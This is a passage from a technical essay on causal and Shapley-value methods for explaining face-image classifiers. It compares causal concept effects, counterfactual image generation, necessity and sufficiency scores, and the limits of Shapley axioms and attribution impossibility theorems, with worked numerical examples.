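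For photographs, the researchers trained a variational autoencoder that takes the attribute as an input. One version of their method draws a random latent vector and decodes it once with the attribute and once without. The other encodes an existing image and decodes it with the attribute reversed. They tested both versions on the bars, on pictures of bathrooms and showers (some with an object pasted in), and on CelebA faces that a network classified as male or female. The second column of the table shows how often the attribute (red, the object or blond hair) occurred in each class.

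| Test | Frequency in the two classes | Reference effect | Random vectors | Encoded images | Difference without intervention | TCAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars | 60%, 40% | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars | 99%, 1% | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms | 60%, 40% | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms | 99%, 1% | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces | 60%, 40% | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
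| Faces | 99%, 1% | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

Random vectors came close to the reference effect in every row, while the two methods without interventions exaggerated the attribute's importance. Encoded images gave only about half the true effect for the strongly biased bars and rooms.

For bars and rooms, the reference effect is exact because the researchers made the images themselves. For faces, it comes from StarGAN, another image-editing network, so the last two rows show only that different generators agree. The close match between StarGAN and the encoded images is not very reassuring, because the encoded images fell far short where the true effect was known.

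Goyal and colleagues also suggest two checks for when the true effect is unknown. The effect of a label on its own score should be large, and the effect of a random dummy attribute should be close to zero. On coloured digits, the method gave 0.152 for the label, where the maximum was about 0.2, and 0.003 for the dummy attribute. A method that fails these checks is probably wrong, but passing them doesn't guarantee that its estimate for a real attribute is correct.

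The causal concept effect is an average, so it can be zero for an attribute that raises the score of half the faces and lowers the score of the other half by the same amount. Its definition also assumes that we can change one attribute without changing the others. Goyal and colleagues note that this assumption can fail when attributes exclude each other, as black and blond hair normally do.

### Effects on individual faces

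Dash, Balasubramanian and Sharma (2020), in *Evaluating and Mitigating Bias in Image Classifiers*, estimate effects for individual images and carry out all three of Pearl's steps. Their method, ImageCFGen, calculates the counterfactual image as

$$x_c=G(E(x,a),\,a_c)$$

The encoder E infers a latent vector from the image x and its attributes a. A causal model sets the chosen attributes to their new values and updates everything they influence, which gives the list a_c. The generator G then combines this list with the original latent vector.

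Dash and colleagues define the importance of an attribute for one image as the classifier's output with the attribute present minus its output with the attribute absent. They average these differences over many images to get a global score. For a CelebA classifier of attractiveness, pale skin had the largest positive influence and baldness the largest negative one.

They also measure bias as the proportion of faces that an edit moves from "unattractive" to "attractive" minus the proportion it moves the other way. They drew 10,000 test images and applied each edit to the faces that lacked the relevant attribute. The table shows most of the edits.

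| Edit | Decisions changed | Of these, changed to "attractive" | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black hair | 10.3% | 58.6% | 0.018 |
| Black hair and pale skin | 18.0% | 93.7% | 0.158 |
| Brown hair | 9.9% | 70.4% | 0.041 |
| Brown hair and pale skin | 18.6% | 94.2% | 0.164 |
| Blond hair | 11.5% | 41.3% | −0.020 |
| Blond hair and pale skin | 15.5% | 73.8% | 0.073 |
| Greater brightness | 19.2% | 49.8% | −0.001 |

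Pale skin raised the bias score for all three hair colours. For blond hair and pale skin, the paper's text describes the 74% as changes to "unattractive", but the table gives the opposite direction, and only that direction fits the positive bias score.

Brightening the image changed more decisions than any other edit, but its bias score was close to zero because the changes went equally often in both directions. A bias score near zero therefore does not mean that a property has no effect on the classifier's decisions.

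Dash and colleagues then trained the classifier further, penalising differences between its outputs for an image and for that image's counterfactual. The bias for black hair and pale skin fell from 0.159 to 0.032, while accuracy hardly changed. The same generator produced the edits for both training and measurement, so the classifier may only have learned to ignore the way this generator makes skin paler. The researchers describe their work as an early prototype unsuitable for deployment.

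ImageCFGen needs a correct causal graph, but the graph alone does not determine the counterfactuals. Two causal models can agree on all observations and the results of all interventions, yet disagree about what would have happened to a particular person. Dash and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming a simple form for the equations and estimating them from the data. They did not edit maleness, because they considered it difficult to draw a causal graph for gender that was free of social bias.

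### Necessity and sufficiency

Alipour and colleagues measure how often a change reverses a decision. Let y be the decision "attractive" and y′ the decision "unattractive", and let a and a′ be the presence and absence of an attribute A. The probabilities of necessity and sufficiency are

$$\mathrm{NEC}=P(y'_{A\leftarrow a'}\mid a,y),\qquad \mathrm{SUF}=P(y_{A\leftarrow a}\mid a',y')$$

The subscript gives the intervention, and the conditions after the bar describe the face before the intervention. Necessity is the probability that a face with the attribute that is labeled attractive would lose that label if the attribute were removed. Sufficiency is the probability that a face without the attribute that is labeled unattractive would be labeled attractive if the attribute were added.

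These two probabilities distinguish the classifiers in the earlier example, if we take "old" as the decision. When either grey hair or glasses is enough, adding one of them to a face without either is sufficient, but a face with both doesn't need both to be classified as old, so neither attribute is necessary. When both are required, each attribute is necessary for a face that has both, but adding only one to a face without either is not sufficient.

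The scores still depend on the group of faces. Suppose either grey hair or glasses is enough for the classifier's decision, and 10% of grey-haired people wear glasses. Changing hair colour reverses the decision for the 90% without glasses, so the necessity of grey hair is 0.90. In a group where 60% of grey-haired people wear glasses, the necessity is 0.40 for the same classifier.

Alipour and colleagues used the shift predictor to increase and decrease each of their six attributes in the 200 generated faces. They assumed that no attribute influences another. Each attribute has four scores, for the necessity and sufficiency of increasing it and of decreasing it. The necessity of an increase is the probability that it would change an attractive face's label to unattractive, so a high value means that not increasing the attribute is necessary for keeping the label.

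The researchers compare edited faces with unedited ones instead of selecting faces by whether they have the attribute. The score for adding make-up therefore includes images of women who already wear heavy make-up, which the original definition would exclude. If adding more make-up barely changes the classifier's output for these images, they lower the score.

They first explained a logistic regression that predicted attractiveness from the attribute classifier's outputs. Maleness, moustache and baldness had negative coefficients, and increasing them had high necessity scores. Youth and heavy make-up had high positive coefficients, and increasing them had the highest sufficiency scores.

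The scores agreed with the coefficients in direction and roughly in order. This is a fairly easy test, because a logistic regression has no interactions on the log-odds scale. It also cannot reveal errors in the attribute classifier, because the same classifier was used to train the shift predictor and to produce the regression's inputs.

For the neural network that classified attractiveness, the changes with the highest sufficiency scores, meaning those most likely to gain a face the label "attractive", were more make-up, blonder hair, greater youth, less maleness and less baldness. Necessity scores measure how likely a change is to remove the label from a face that has it. They were highest for increases in baldness, moustache or maleness and for decreases in youth, make-up or blond hair. The scores appear only in bar charts, and they are imprecise because the sample has only 200 faces.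 If 100 of those count as attractive, a necessity score of 0.50 has a standard error of 0.05.

Both scores count changes in the decision and ignore how much the classifier's output changes. If the threshold is 0.50, an edit that raises the output from 0.49 to 0.51 counts in full, while one that raises it from 0.10 to 0.49 is not counted. This suits someone who cares only about the decision, but it can hide a strong influence on faces far from the threshold.

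### What would happen if a young face were old

The most detailed causal account of image attributes comes from Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*. Their framework has three parts: the classifier h, a generator that turns attributes into an image, and a causal model of how the attributes influence one another. For a face that the classifier considers young, the probability that ageing is sufficient to change the decision is

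$$\sum_{c}P\bigl(c_{do(\text{Young}=0)}\mid \text{face}\bigr)\;\mathbf 1\bigl[h(x_c)=\text{old}\bigr]$$

Here c ranges over the possible combinations of grey hair and glasses, the two attributes that youth influences in the causal model, and x_c is the aged face with combination c. The last factor is 1 if the classifier labels that image old and 0 otherwise, so the formula adds up the probabilities of all combinations that change the decision.

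The researchers applied the framework to two CelebA classifiers, one for youth and one for attractiveness, with StarGAN as the generator. They used a program to infer from the data which attributes depend on each other, and a large language model to set most of the causal directions. They themselves specified that age and gender are independent, because they considered the correlation in CelebA spurious. They also made smiling and having a big nose conditionally independent, meaning that neither gives information about the other once certain other attributes are known.

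In one example, the generator produced four older versions of the face of a young woman without grey hair or glasses. The classifier still labelled her young in the version with neither, but old in the versions with grey hair, glasses or both. The sufficiency of ageing was therefore 0.121, the probability that she would have at least one of the two if she were old.

Part of this figure comes from the causal model, which assumes that 77.4% of people never have grey hair, 15.1% have it only if they are old and male, and 7.1% have it if they are old, whatever their gender. A few rarer types make up the rest. For a young woman whose hair is not grey, this gives a probability of about 0.07 that ageing would turn it grey. The remaining 0.05 comes from glasses without grey hair.

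The sufficiency score therefore depends on celebrities' hair as much as on the classifier. If half of such women had grey hair when old, the score would be at least 0.50, even with the same classifier and four images. Bjøru and colleagues note that few people in CelebA have grey hair, and suggest adjusting these probabilities if the explanation should match the general population.

The researchers also calculated the lowest and highest values that any causal model consistent with their graph and data could give. For this woman, the range was narrow, from 0.121 to 0.138. They warn that for unusual faces it can extend from 0 to 1, in which case two causal models could fit the data equally well and give opposite explanations, each with complete certainty.

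The next table shows the sufficiency of single changes over all test faces that the classifier considered young and to which the change applied.

| Change | Probability that the decision becomes "old" |
|---|---|
| Make the face older | 0.972 |
| Make the hair grey | 0.318 |
| Add glasses | 0.002 |
| Remove make-up | 0.000 |

Grey hair was sufficient for 58.0% of the men but only 18.1% of the women, which could prompt a developer to look for bias. A table of single changes doesn't show the effects of combinations. For example, glasses almost never changed the decision by themselves, but adding them to the older version of the young woman did.

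Bjøru and colleagues compared sufficiency with TCAV for the attractiveness classifier. Among young women classified as unattractive, adding arched eyebrows changed the classification to attractive for only 3.4%. Yet TCAV gave arched eyebrows a score of 0.995 for women, the highest of all the changes. Part of this gap arises because TCAV fully counts even a small push toward "attractive", whether or not it ever changes a decision.

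But the two methods also differ on the direction of an effect. Removing arched eyebrows changed the classifier's label to attractive for 8.5% of the women who had them, while TCAV scored the removal at only 0.011. Bjøru and colleagues suggest that TCAV may respond to attributes that accompany arched eyebrows. The classifier's true rule is unknown, so the comparison cannot show which method is right.

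### Total and direct effects

The total effect of an intervention on age includes everything that ageing would cause, such as grey hair, while the direct effect is what remains when the other listed attributes keep their original values. Bjøru and colleagues calculated sufficiency both ways.

| Change | Total effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Make the young woman in the example older | 0.121 | 0.000 |
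| Make all young faces older | 0.972 | 0.966 |
| Give make-up to young women classified as unattractive | 0.410 | 0.353 |

The choice makes little difference for all young faces taken together, but it determines whether ageing has any effect for the woman in the example. The results for make-up differ because, in the causal model, make-up can change the apparent shape of the nose and eyebrows.

Bjøru and colleagues prefer total effects because these do not depend on how many attributes are listed. If youth is the only attribute listed, its direct effect equals its total effect, because changes to hair, skin and other features that come with age all count as part of the direct effect. If grey hair is added to the list, the part of the effect that works through hair is no longer direct. If the list contained every visible sign of age, youth would have no direct effect, even though the classifier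 had not changed.

However, a total effect combines the classifier's behaviour with facts about the world. If ageing changes a decision only because it turns hair grey, the total effect of age does not show that the classifier responds to hair rather than wrinkles. An incorrect arrow in the causal graph can also change the result. The graph for attractiveness has an arrow from gender to smiling, which the researchers admit may not be causal. With this arrow, making a face male could also remove its smile, and the total effect of gender would include the effect of losing the smile.

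Which effect to measure depends on the question. Someone who wonders how a classifier will treat him in twenty years needs the total effect of age, but if he is deciding whether to dye his hair, he needs the effect of hair colour with his age held fixed.

The causal graph also determines what counts as a faulty edit. Alipour and colleagues noticed that their edits changed other attributes besides the intended one. They first present this as evidence that the shift predictor produces realistic faces, but in their conclusion they list the failure to separate attributes as a drawback. Only the second view is consistent with their assumption that the attributes are independent. They propose learning a causal model, which would let them calculate direct and indirect effects.

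### Shapley values with a causal graph

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that shares and causal graphs are compatible. One way to combine them is to change which orders of the players count. In *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019), each order π has a weight w(π), and the share of player i is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{\pi}w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{players before } i \text{ and } i)-v(\text{players before } i)\bigr]$$

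If all orders have equal weight, this is the ordinary Shapley value. A user who has a causal graph can allow only orders in which causes come before their effects. The shares then satisfy every axiom except symmetry. According to the survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022), even incomplete causal knowledge is useful. A user who knows only that age causes the other attributes can put age first and weight all orders of the rest equally.

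*Causal Shapley Values* (2020) instead changes the value function. The value of a coalition becomes the average score after an intervention that sets its members to their values in the explained case:

$$v(S)=\mathbb E\bigl[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\bigr]$$

The players outside S respond to this intervention according to the causal graph, so the shares reflect total effects.

An example shows how the two methods differ. Suppose half the people in a dataset are old with grey hair and half are young without it. Age causes grey hair. One classifier uses only hair colour and another uses only signs of age in the skin, and each outputs 1 for "old" and 0 for "young". We explain each classifier's score for an old, grey-haired face relative to the average score of 0.50.

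| Method | Hair classifier: age | Hair classifier: hair | Skin classifier: age | Skin classifier: hair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random baseline | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Conditional expectation | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Asymmetric, age first, with conditional expectation | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Causal | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0 |

The random baseline gives all the credit to the attribute the classifier uses. Causal Shapley values also give age some credit for the hair classifier's decision, because ageing turns the hair grey. They give hair no credit for the skin classifier's decision, because dyeing hair does not age the skin. The asymmetric values are the same for both classifiers, so they cannot show which one uses hair.

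This supports the claim in *Causal Shapley Values* that its method uses causal knowledge more directly than asymmetric values do, but the method also requires more of that knowledge. In *shapr* (2025), a software package for both methods, users must provide at least a partial causal order, and for causal Shapley values they must also specify which groups of attributes have hidden common causes. With images, the calculation would need a generator and several pictures for many coalitions, since an older face can appear with or without grey hair and glasses.

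A causal graph does not solve the problem with the classifier that needs either grey hair or glasses. If neither attribute influences the other, and the reference is the same face with neither, causal Shapley values still give each attribute a share of 1/2, even though removing just one of them does not change the classifier's output.

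## What the Shapley axioms guarantee when a generator makes the inputs

The main argument for the Shapley value over other ways of dividing a score is its axioms, and Lahiri and colleagues promise explanations "with strong axiomatic guarantees". Their attributions satisfy all four axioms (efficiency, symmetry, null player and linearity). But the axioms concern the scores of the 32 edited faces, whereas a reader wants to know how the target classifier responds to age or make-up.

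### The function that the axioms describe

Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) point out in *The Explanation Game – Rekindled* that Shapley values satisfy the axioms for any value function. The shares would satisfy them even if the 32 coalition values were random numbers, so the axioms can't be used to tell a good image editor from a bad one.

Sundararajan and Najmi trace the difficulty to having two functions, the model f and the value function v. The axioms hold for v, but people naturally want to read them as properties of f. In the 2022 pipeline, v combines the shift predictor, the generator and, last, the target classifier, so the axioms describe this combination and not the classifier alone. The same is true of the method by De Mijolla and colleagues, which applies the Shapley value to a decoder combined with a classifier.

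| Axiom | What holds for the combined function | Does it carry over to the target classifier? |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The shares add up to the difference in score between the fully edited face and the face with no requested edits | Yes for the total, no for the individual shares |
| Symmetry | Two edits with the same effect in every combination get equal shares | Only if the two edits are equally strong and clean |
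| Null player | An edit that never changes the score gets zero | Only if the edit changes nothing but its own attribute |
| Linearity | The shares for a weighted sum of classifiers are the weighted sum of their shares | Yes, if all the classifiers score the same images |

When edits differ in strength, symmetry does not guarantee equal shares for attributes to which the classifier is equally sensitive. Suppose a classifier's score rises by 0.5 for each unit of youth and by 0.5 for each unit of make-up. If the shift predictor raises youth by 0.2 and make-up by 0.8, their shares are 0.10 and 0.40. Equal shares can also come from a strong edit to an attribute that matters little and a weak edit to one that matters a lot.

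Only the linearity axiom carries over fully. Once the 32 images exist, the value function is the classifier's score on each of them, so averaging two classifiers' scores averages their shares. A developer can also subtract an old classifier's shares from a new one's to explain how the score changed after retraining. Both work only on the scale of the score itself, since averaging probabilities is different from averaging log-odds.

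In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues question the additivity axiom. They argue that the sum of two games has no especially meaningful interpretation, and they cite game theorists who call the axiom "mathematically convenient". For classifiers, though, the sum is meaningful because developers often average the outputs of several models.

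### An ignored attribute can receive credit

According to *Asymmetric Shapley values*, the null-player axiom is appealing because it assigns zero to a feature completely disconnected from the model's output. An auditor could use this guarantee to show that a classifier ignores age, but the guarantee fails if the edit for age also changes something the classifier uses.

Suppose a classifier responds only to make-up and gives a score of 0 to a face without it. The make-up edit alone raises the score to 0.6. The "young" edit also adds a little make-up, so it alone raises the score to 0.3, and both edits together raise it to 0.9. "Young" adds 0.3 whether it comes first or second, so age gets a Shapley value of 0.3 and make-up gets 0.6. The null-player axiom still holds, because the "young" edit changes the score and so is not a null player in this game.

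The opposite error, in which an attribute the classifier uses receives zero, can also occur. Suppose a second classifier uses both attributes, and making a face younger raises its score by 0.3. If the "young" edit also removes make-up, which lowers the score by 0.3, the two effects cancel and age receives zero. The table gives each change in score relative to the original face.

| | Make-up only, clean edits | Make-up only, "young" adds make-up | Both used, "young" removes make-up |
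|---|---|---|---|
| Change after "young" | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Change after make-up | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Change after both | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Share of age | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
| Share of make-up | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The first and last columns are identical, although one classifier ignores age and the other uses it. No calculation on the scores alone could tell the two classifiers apart; that would require looking at what each edit did to the image.

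The training loss does not rule out such edits. Its attribute term covers only the requested attributes, and its distance term penalises how far the latent vector moves, regardless of what changes in the image. If the shortest move that makes a face look younger also adds make-up, the loss favours that move.

### Why a correct total proves little

In all three columns, the shares add up exactly to the change in score. Efficiency therefore cannot serve as evidence that the shares are faithful to the classifier. The reason is visible in the calculation for a single order of edits:

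$$[v(A)-v(\text{none})]+[v(A,B)-v(A)]=v(A,B)-v(\text{none})$$

The intermediate score v(A) cancels when the Shapley values are added, so it doesn't affect their total. If a faulty image had raised v(young) from 0.3 to 0.7 in the second column, age would have received 0.5 and make-up 0.4, which still add up to 0.9. With five attributes, the total would still be correct even if 30 of the 32 images were meaningless.

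Comparing the total with the change in score can reveal an arithmetic mistake or a mix-up of images. The close agreement in the four published pairs suggests that the calculation is free of such mistakes, but it provides no evidence about the edits. Efficiency also isn't a reason to prefer the Shapley value to cruder rules, since assigning the whole change to one attribute gives the right total too.

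### The face with no requested edits

The total refers to the original face only if the shift predictor returns the latent vector unchanged when no attribute is set. Lahiri and colleagues assume this, writing that a zero "instructs" the shift predictor to leave an attribute alone. With no attributes set, only the distance term of the loss remains, and it is smallest when the vector does not move. Training therefore favors returning the original face but does not guarantee it, because the same parameters must also produce large shifts for other attribute settings.

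It is also unclear how requests are encoded, which adds to the doubt. The training algorithm draws a request of five zeros about one time in 32. If zero meant "absent" during training, the network would have learned to remove all five attributes when given that request, instead of leaving the face unchanged.

Suppose the original face scores 0.20, the face the generator returns when asked for no edits scores 0.25, and the fully edited face scores 0.90. The Shapley values then add up to 0.65, but the original and fully edited faces shown to the reader differ by 0.70. Using the original image for the empty coalition corrects the total, but it splits the extra 0.05 equally among the five attributes. Each gains 0.01, including any whose edit has no effect.

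For the published pairs, the shares match the changes in score to within 0.03. Either the empty request hardly changed these faces, or the software used the original images for the empty coalition. Measuring the discrepancy directly would take only one extra image per face. A simple correction would also remove it without retraining:

$$\hat z=z+M(z,a)-M(z,0)$$

Here M is the shift predictor, z is the original latent vector and a is the request. When a = 0, the last two terms cancel and the result is exactly z. The correction guarantees nothing about partial requests, in which the shift predictor must change some attributes and leave others unchanged.

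### Many games for one model

Sundararajan and Najmi criticize researchers for citing a uniqueness theorem but then choosing among many value functions that give very different results. One common choice, averaging the model's output over matching cases, can give every feature the same share whatever the model does. This happens when each feature value of the explained case is unique in the data, because matching on any single feature then leaves only that case. The first feature in each order receives the whole difference from the average and the others receive nothing, so averaging over all orders gives equal shares.

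This happens easily with continuous measurements. In their study of diabetes progression, a tiny amount of noise in the data gave sex and body mass index identical attributions. Treating similar values as matches reduced this sensitivity, but the attributions then depended on how similar values had to be to count as matches.

A game between two images avoids this problem because it doesn't average over a dataset. It corresponds to Baseline Shapley, the fixed-baseline method that Sundararajan and Najmi recommend. Baseline Shapley gives zero to any feature the model never uses. It also has its own uniqueness theorem, which requires two further properties. Changing a feature's units must not alter its share, and raising a feature must not lower its share if the model's output never falls as that feature rises.

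These further properties are needed because the four original axioms allow more than one rule for features that vary continuously. Take the function (x₁ + x₂)³ with the reference (0, 0) and the input (5, 1), where its value is 216. Baseline Shapley gives the two features 170 and 46, while Integrated Gradients, which changes both features gradually and together, gives them 180 and 36. Both methods satisfy all four axioms. The pipeline has a single answer only because it treats each edit as either made or not made, although a shift predictor could also make partial edits, such as applying half of the change that makes a face younger.

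Baseline Shapley still requires choosing a counterpart and an editor. Two generators may make the same face "older" in different ways, which defines two different games for the same classifier. Sundararajan and Najmi defend the choice of reference as useful flexibility. For example, the reference for a rejected loan applicant can have the applicant's age, so the explanation covers only things the applicant can change. Leaving age out of the request to an image editor can have the same effect.

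### Missing values and redundant attributes

Kumar and colleagues describe a dilemma over missing features. Averaging over matching cases can credit features the model doesn't use, while drawing missing values independently creates impossible inputs. If a dataset's third feature is the product of the first two, replacing only the third produces a case unlike any in the model's training data. A dishonest developer could exploit this by building a model that discriminates on ordinary cases but not on the artificial ones used to explain it.

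Lahiri and colleagues cite this criticism, and their use of complete edited images avoids the dilemma, which is an advantage over hiding pixels. The edited images may still be unusual inputs for the classifier, particularly when an edit creates a combination of attributes that was rare in the generator's training data. The classifier might also treat generated faces differently from photographs if it can distinguish the two.

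Using edited faces does not prevent another problem that Kumar and colleagues identify, which arises when two features carry the same information. In the first example, with blond hair and make-up, we could add lipstick as a third player. Its edit might have exactly the same effect as the make-up edit, and making both edits might have the same effect as making either one.

| Players | Blond hair | Make-up | Lipstick | Total |
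|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hair and make-up | 0.45 | 0.25 | – | 0.70 |
| Hair, make-up and lipstick | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |

The classifier and the fully edited face are the same in both rows, but make-up loses more than half its share, and hair gains credit because it is now more often added to a face that already has make-up. Two auditors could reach different conclusions about make-up by choosing different attribute lists. Grouping related attributes into one player would prevent this, as would a causal order that gives the redundant attribute zero credit. Kumar and colleagues reply that attributions then become sensitive to how much the user already knows about the features.

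Averaging is also a problem when a score depends on a combination of attributes. If the score rises only after all five edits, each attribute receives a fifth of the rise, however much its edit changed the face. Kumar and colleagues similarly prove that when a model multiplies independent features centred on zero, all the features get equal shares, even if one value is much larger than the rest.

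They also doubt that people want such a division at all. In their example, a beetle grows long wings if the temperature is right and it has either of two mutations. People prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is. A defender can point out that the Shapley value also ranks the temperature first. If a beetle with the right temperature and both mutations is compared with one that has none of the three, the temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6.

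Kumar and colleagues are closer to Lahiri and colleagues on the need for contrast. They accept that Shapley values can answer the question "Why f(x) rather than f(r)?" for a chosen reference r, and a pair of faces provides such a reference. They still worry about how people use the answer. They cite a survey in which many data scientists misunderstood SHAP's output but still relied on it, and an experiment that found no evidence that SHAP helped people judge whether predictions were correct.

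### An impossibility theorem

Many people use attributions to predict what would happen if a feature changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that such predictions can be no better than guessing. The result covers every attribution method that is both linear and complete, where "complete" is the paper's word for efficient. "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients satisfy both conditions.

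The core of the proof is that a feature's attribution and the model's behaviour near x can vary independently. For any behaviour in a small interval around the feature's current value and any attribution, a sufficiently flexible class of models contains one with both, because changing the model outside the interval can produce the required attribution.

For example, make-up might range from 0 in the reference to 1 in the explained face. One classifier's score rises steadily from 0.20 to 0.80. Another classifier's score rises from 0.20 to 0.95 at a make-up level of 0.75, then falls to 0.80. Make-up receives an attribution of 0.60 in both cases, but removing a little of it from the explained face would lower the first score and raise the second.

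Bilodeau and colleagues express the result in terms of a test that uses only the attributions to decide between two possible behaviours. Its specificity is the guaranteed probability of recognising the first behaviour, and its sensitivity is the guaranteed probability of recognising the second. For every such test,

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

Tossing a coin reaches this limit, with 0.5 for both. The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, so attributions can still work well for particular models.

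The researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and explained 20 examples per network. They used the attributions to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed about as well as guessing. Simpler methods that examine the model only near the example sometimes did better on tabular data. On images, where the features were single pixels, no method clearly beat guessing.

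The theorem does not apply directly to a game in which each attribute is either edited or left alone. It assumes features that vary continuously, although Bilodeau and colleagues say the proof extends to features with more than a few distinct values. It also requires references outside the small interval of interest, and an attribute with only two settings has no such interval. In a game with one attribute, the Shapley value is the exact effect of the edit. The theorem is relevant to whether slightly more make-up would help, because make-up in a real image varies continuously.

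A simpler version of the problem appears even in the on-off game when there are several attributes. In the earlier example with baldness, maleness had a positive share even though raising it alone lowered the original face's score. Nagarajan and colleagues found a similar pattern in photographs.

Defenders can reply that the Shapley value has a different purpose, which is to divide the whole difference between two cases. Bilodeau and colleagues would accept part of this, since they recommend defining the task first and then running the model on the inputs that matter for it. The pipeline has already done much of that work. Readers can judge a single edit directly from the score after it, which is another reason to publish all 32 scores.

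### When the deciding feature receives nothing

Other critics start from logic. They call a set of features sufficient if fixing those features at their current values guarantees the prediction, whatever values the others take. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one sufficient set that would stop being sufficient if any feature were removed. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) presents functions for which a relevant feature has a Shapley value of zero while an irrelevant one has a larger value. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the argument by proving that, for yes-or-no functions with any number of variables, irrelevant features can appear more important than relevant ones. Better estimation would not fix this problem because it occurs with exact Shapley values.

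*Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) gives an example with two features. The model outputs 1 whenever the first feature is 1. If the first feature is 0, it outputs −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when the second is 1. For the input (1, 1), the first feature alone guarantees the output, so the second is irrelevant. However, when the value function averages over all four equally likely inputs, the first feature receives a Shapley value of 0 and the second receives 0.25.

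Using one reference at a time shows where these numbers come from, and whether a comparison between two cases avoids the problem.

| Reference | Output at the reference | Share of feature 1 | Share of feature 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of the four | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 |

The first feature gets zero because two opposite shares cancel, which cannot happen with a single reference. But with the reference (0, 0), the irrelevant feature still receives twice as much as the relevant one, so the criticism also applies to a game between two images. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024) likewise write in *Towards trustable SHAP scores* that value functions based on a fixed reference also have critical limitations.

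Whether the second feature's share of 1.0 is wrong depends on the question. The feature should receive nothing if we want to know what guarantees the output for (1, 1). But it has a role if we want to know why (1, 1) and (0, 0) have different outputs, because changing it from 0 to 1 while the first feature is still 0 raises the output by 2. Lahiri and colleagues ask the second question, so a defender can accept the calculation and still reject the label "misleading". This defence fails if the reader takes an attribute's large share to mean that changing that attribute alone would alter the decision.

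The critics have moved towards defending the Shapley value. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (2023) calls Shapley values for explanation "fundamentally flawed" and suggests that the calculation counts sets of features it should exclude. In their later papers, Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva blame the value function instead and propose new ones based on sufficiency. A simple version gives a set of features the value 1 if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, and 0 otherwise. With this value function, the first feature in the example above receives a Shapley value of 1 and the second receives 0.

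The same idea could work with edited faces. Using the 32 scores, a program could find which sets of attributes keep the decision unchanged as long as nobody edits them, and then compute Shapley values from those sets. The result would hold only for the edits made, whereas the critics want a guarantee over all possible inputs. Any faults in the images would also affect the result.

### Rankings that change after retraining

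*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete. This problem appears only when we compare models. The proof assumes only the "Rashomon property", which means that equally good models can rely on different features. Suppose one classifier relies more on youth and an equally accurate one relies more on make-up. A ranking that is faithful to each must put youth first for one and make-up first for the other, so it is not stable. Leaving the two attributes unranked would avoid the conflict, but the ranking would then be incomplete. The paper includes a version of the proof verified by the proof-checking program Lean.

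This result does not affect an explanation of one trained classifier, because its ranking need not hold for any other model. But a company that retrains its classifier every month cannot assume that last month's explanation still applies, even if accuracy has not changed. The problem is likely to arise with faces, since attributes such as youth and make-up often occur together and a network can learn to rely on either. The auditor would have to explain each new version, using the same images so that any change in the shares comes from the classifier.

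## Whether an edit changes only the attribute it names

When an edit also changes a second attribute, the Shapley values can credit an attribute the classifier ignores, as in the example of the "young" edit that added make-up. Lahiri and colleagues do not measure what each edit changed, so readers cannot tell how much this affects their results.

### Where entanglement comes from

One cause of unintended changes is the training data. Some attributes nearly always occur together in photographs, and a generator learns these combinations. If its training data contains thousands of bald men and hardly any bald women, an edit that makes a woman bald may also make her face more masculine.

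The shift predictor adds to this problem because Alipour and colleagues want it to approximate the distribution of latent vectors that have the requested attributes. Suppose 95% of the bald faces in that distribution are men. Replacing a picture of a woman with a random bald face from it would then produce a man 95% of the time, but the Shapley calculation needs the same woman without her hair. This conflict may explain why Alipour and colleagues present the unrequested changes in their edited faces both as realism and as a drawback.

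The training loss is another cause, since it favours the shortest move even when that move changes other attributes. A simple model shows how large the unwanted change can be. Suppose the strength of attribute i is wᵢ · z, where z is the latent vector and wᵢ is a direction of length 1. The shortest move that raises attribute i by δ goes straight along wᵢ. It also changes attribute j by

$$\Delta_j=\delta\,(w_i\cdot w_j)=\delta\cos\theta$$

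where θ is the angle between the two directions. Keeping attribute j fixed requires a different move, of length δ/sin θ. If cos θ is 0.6, the shortest move passes on 60% of the change to the other attribute, and the clean move is 25% longer. An extra term in the loss could make the clean move worthwhile:

$$\eta\sum_{j\notin R}\bigl|y_j(\hat z)-y_j(z)\bigr|$$

Here R is the set of requested attributes, y_j is the attribute classifier's output for attribute j before and after the edit, and η sets the size of the penalty. The attribute classifier already produces these outputs, so the term would add little computation. But it would discourage only changes that the classifier can detect, and the classifier makes errors.

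### Errors that the two classifiers share

The attribute classifier, which judges the edits during training, shares its VGG network and CelebA training data with the target classifier, so the two may make the same mistakes.

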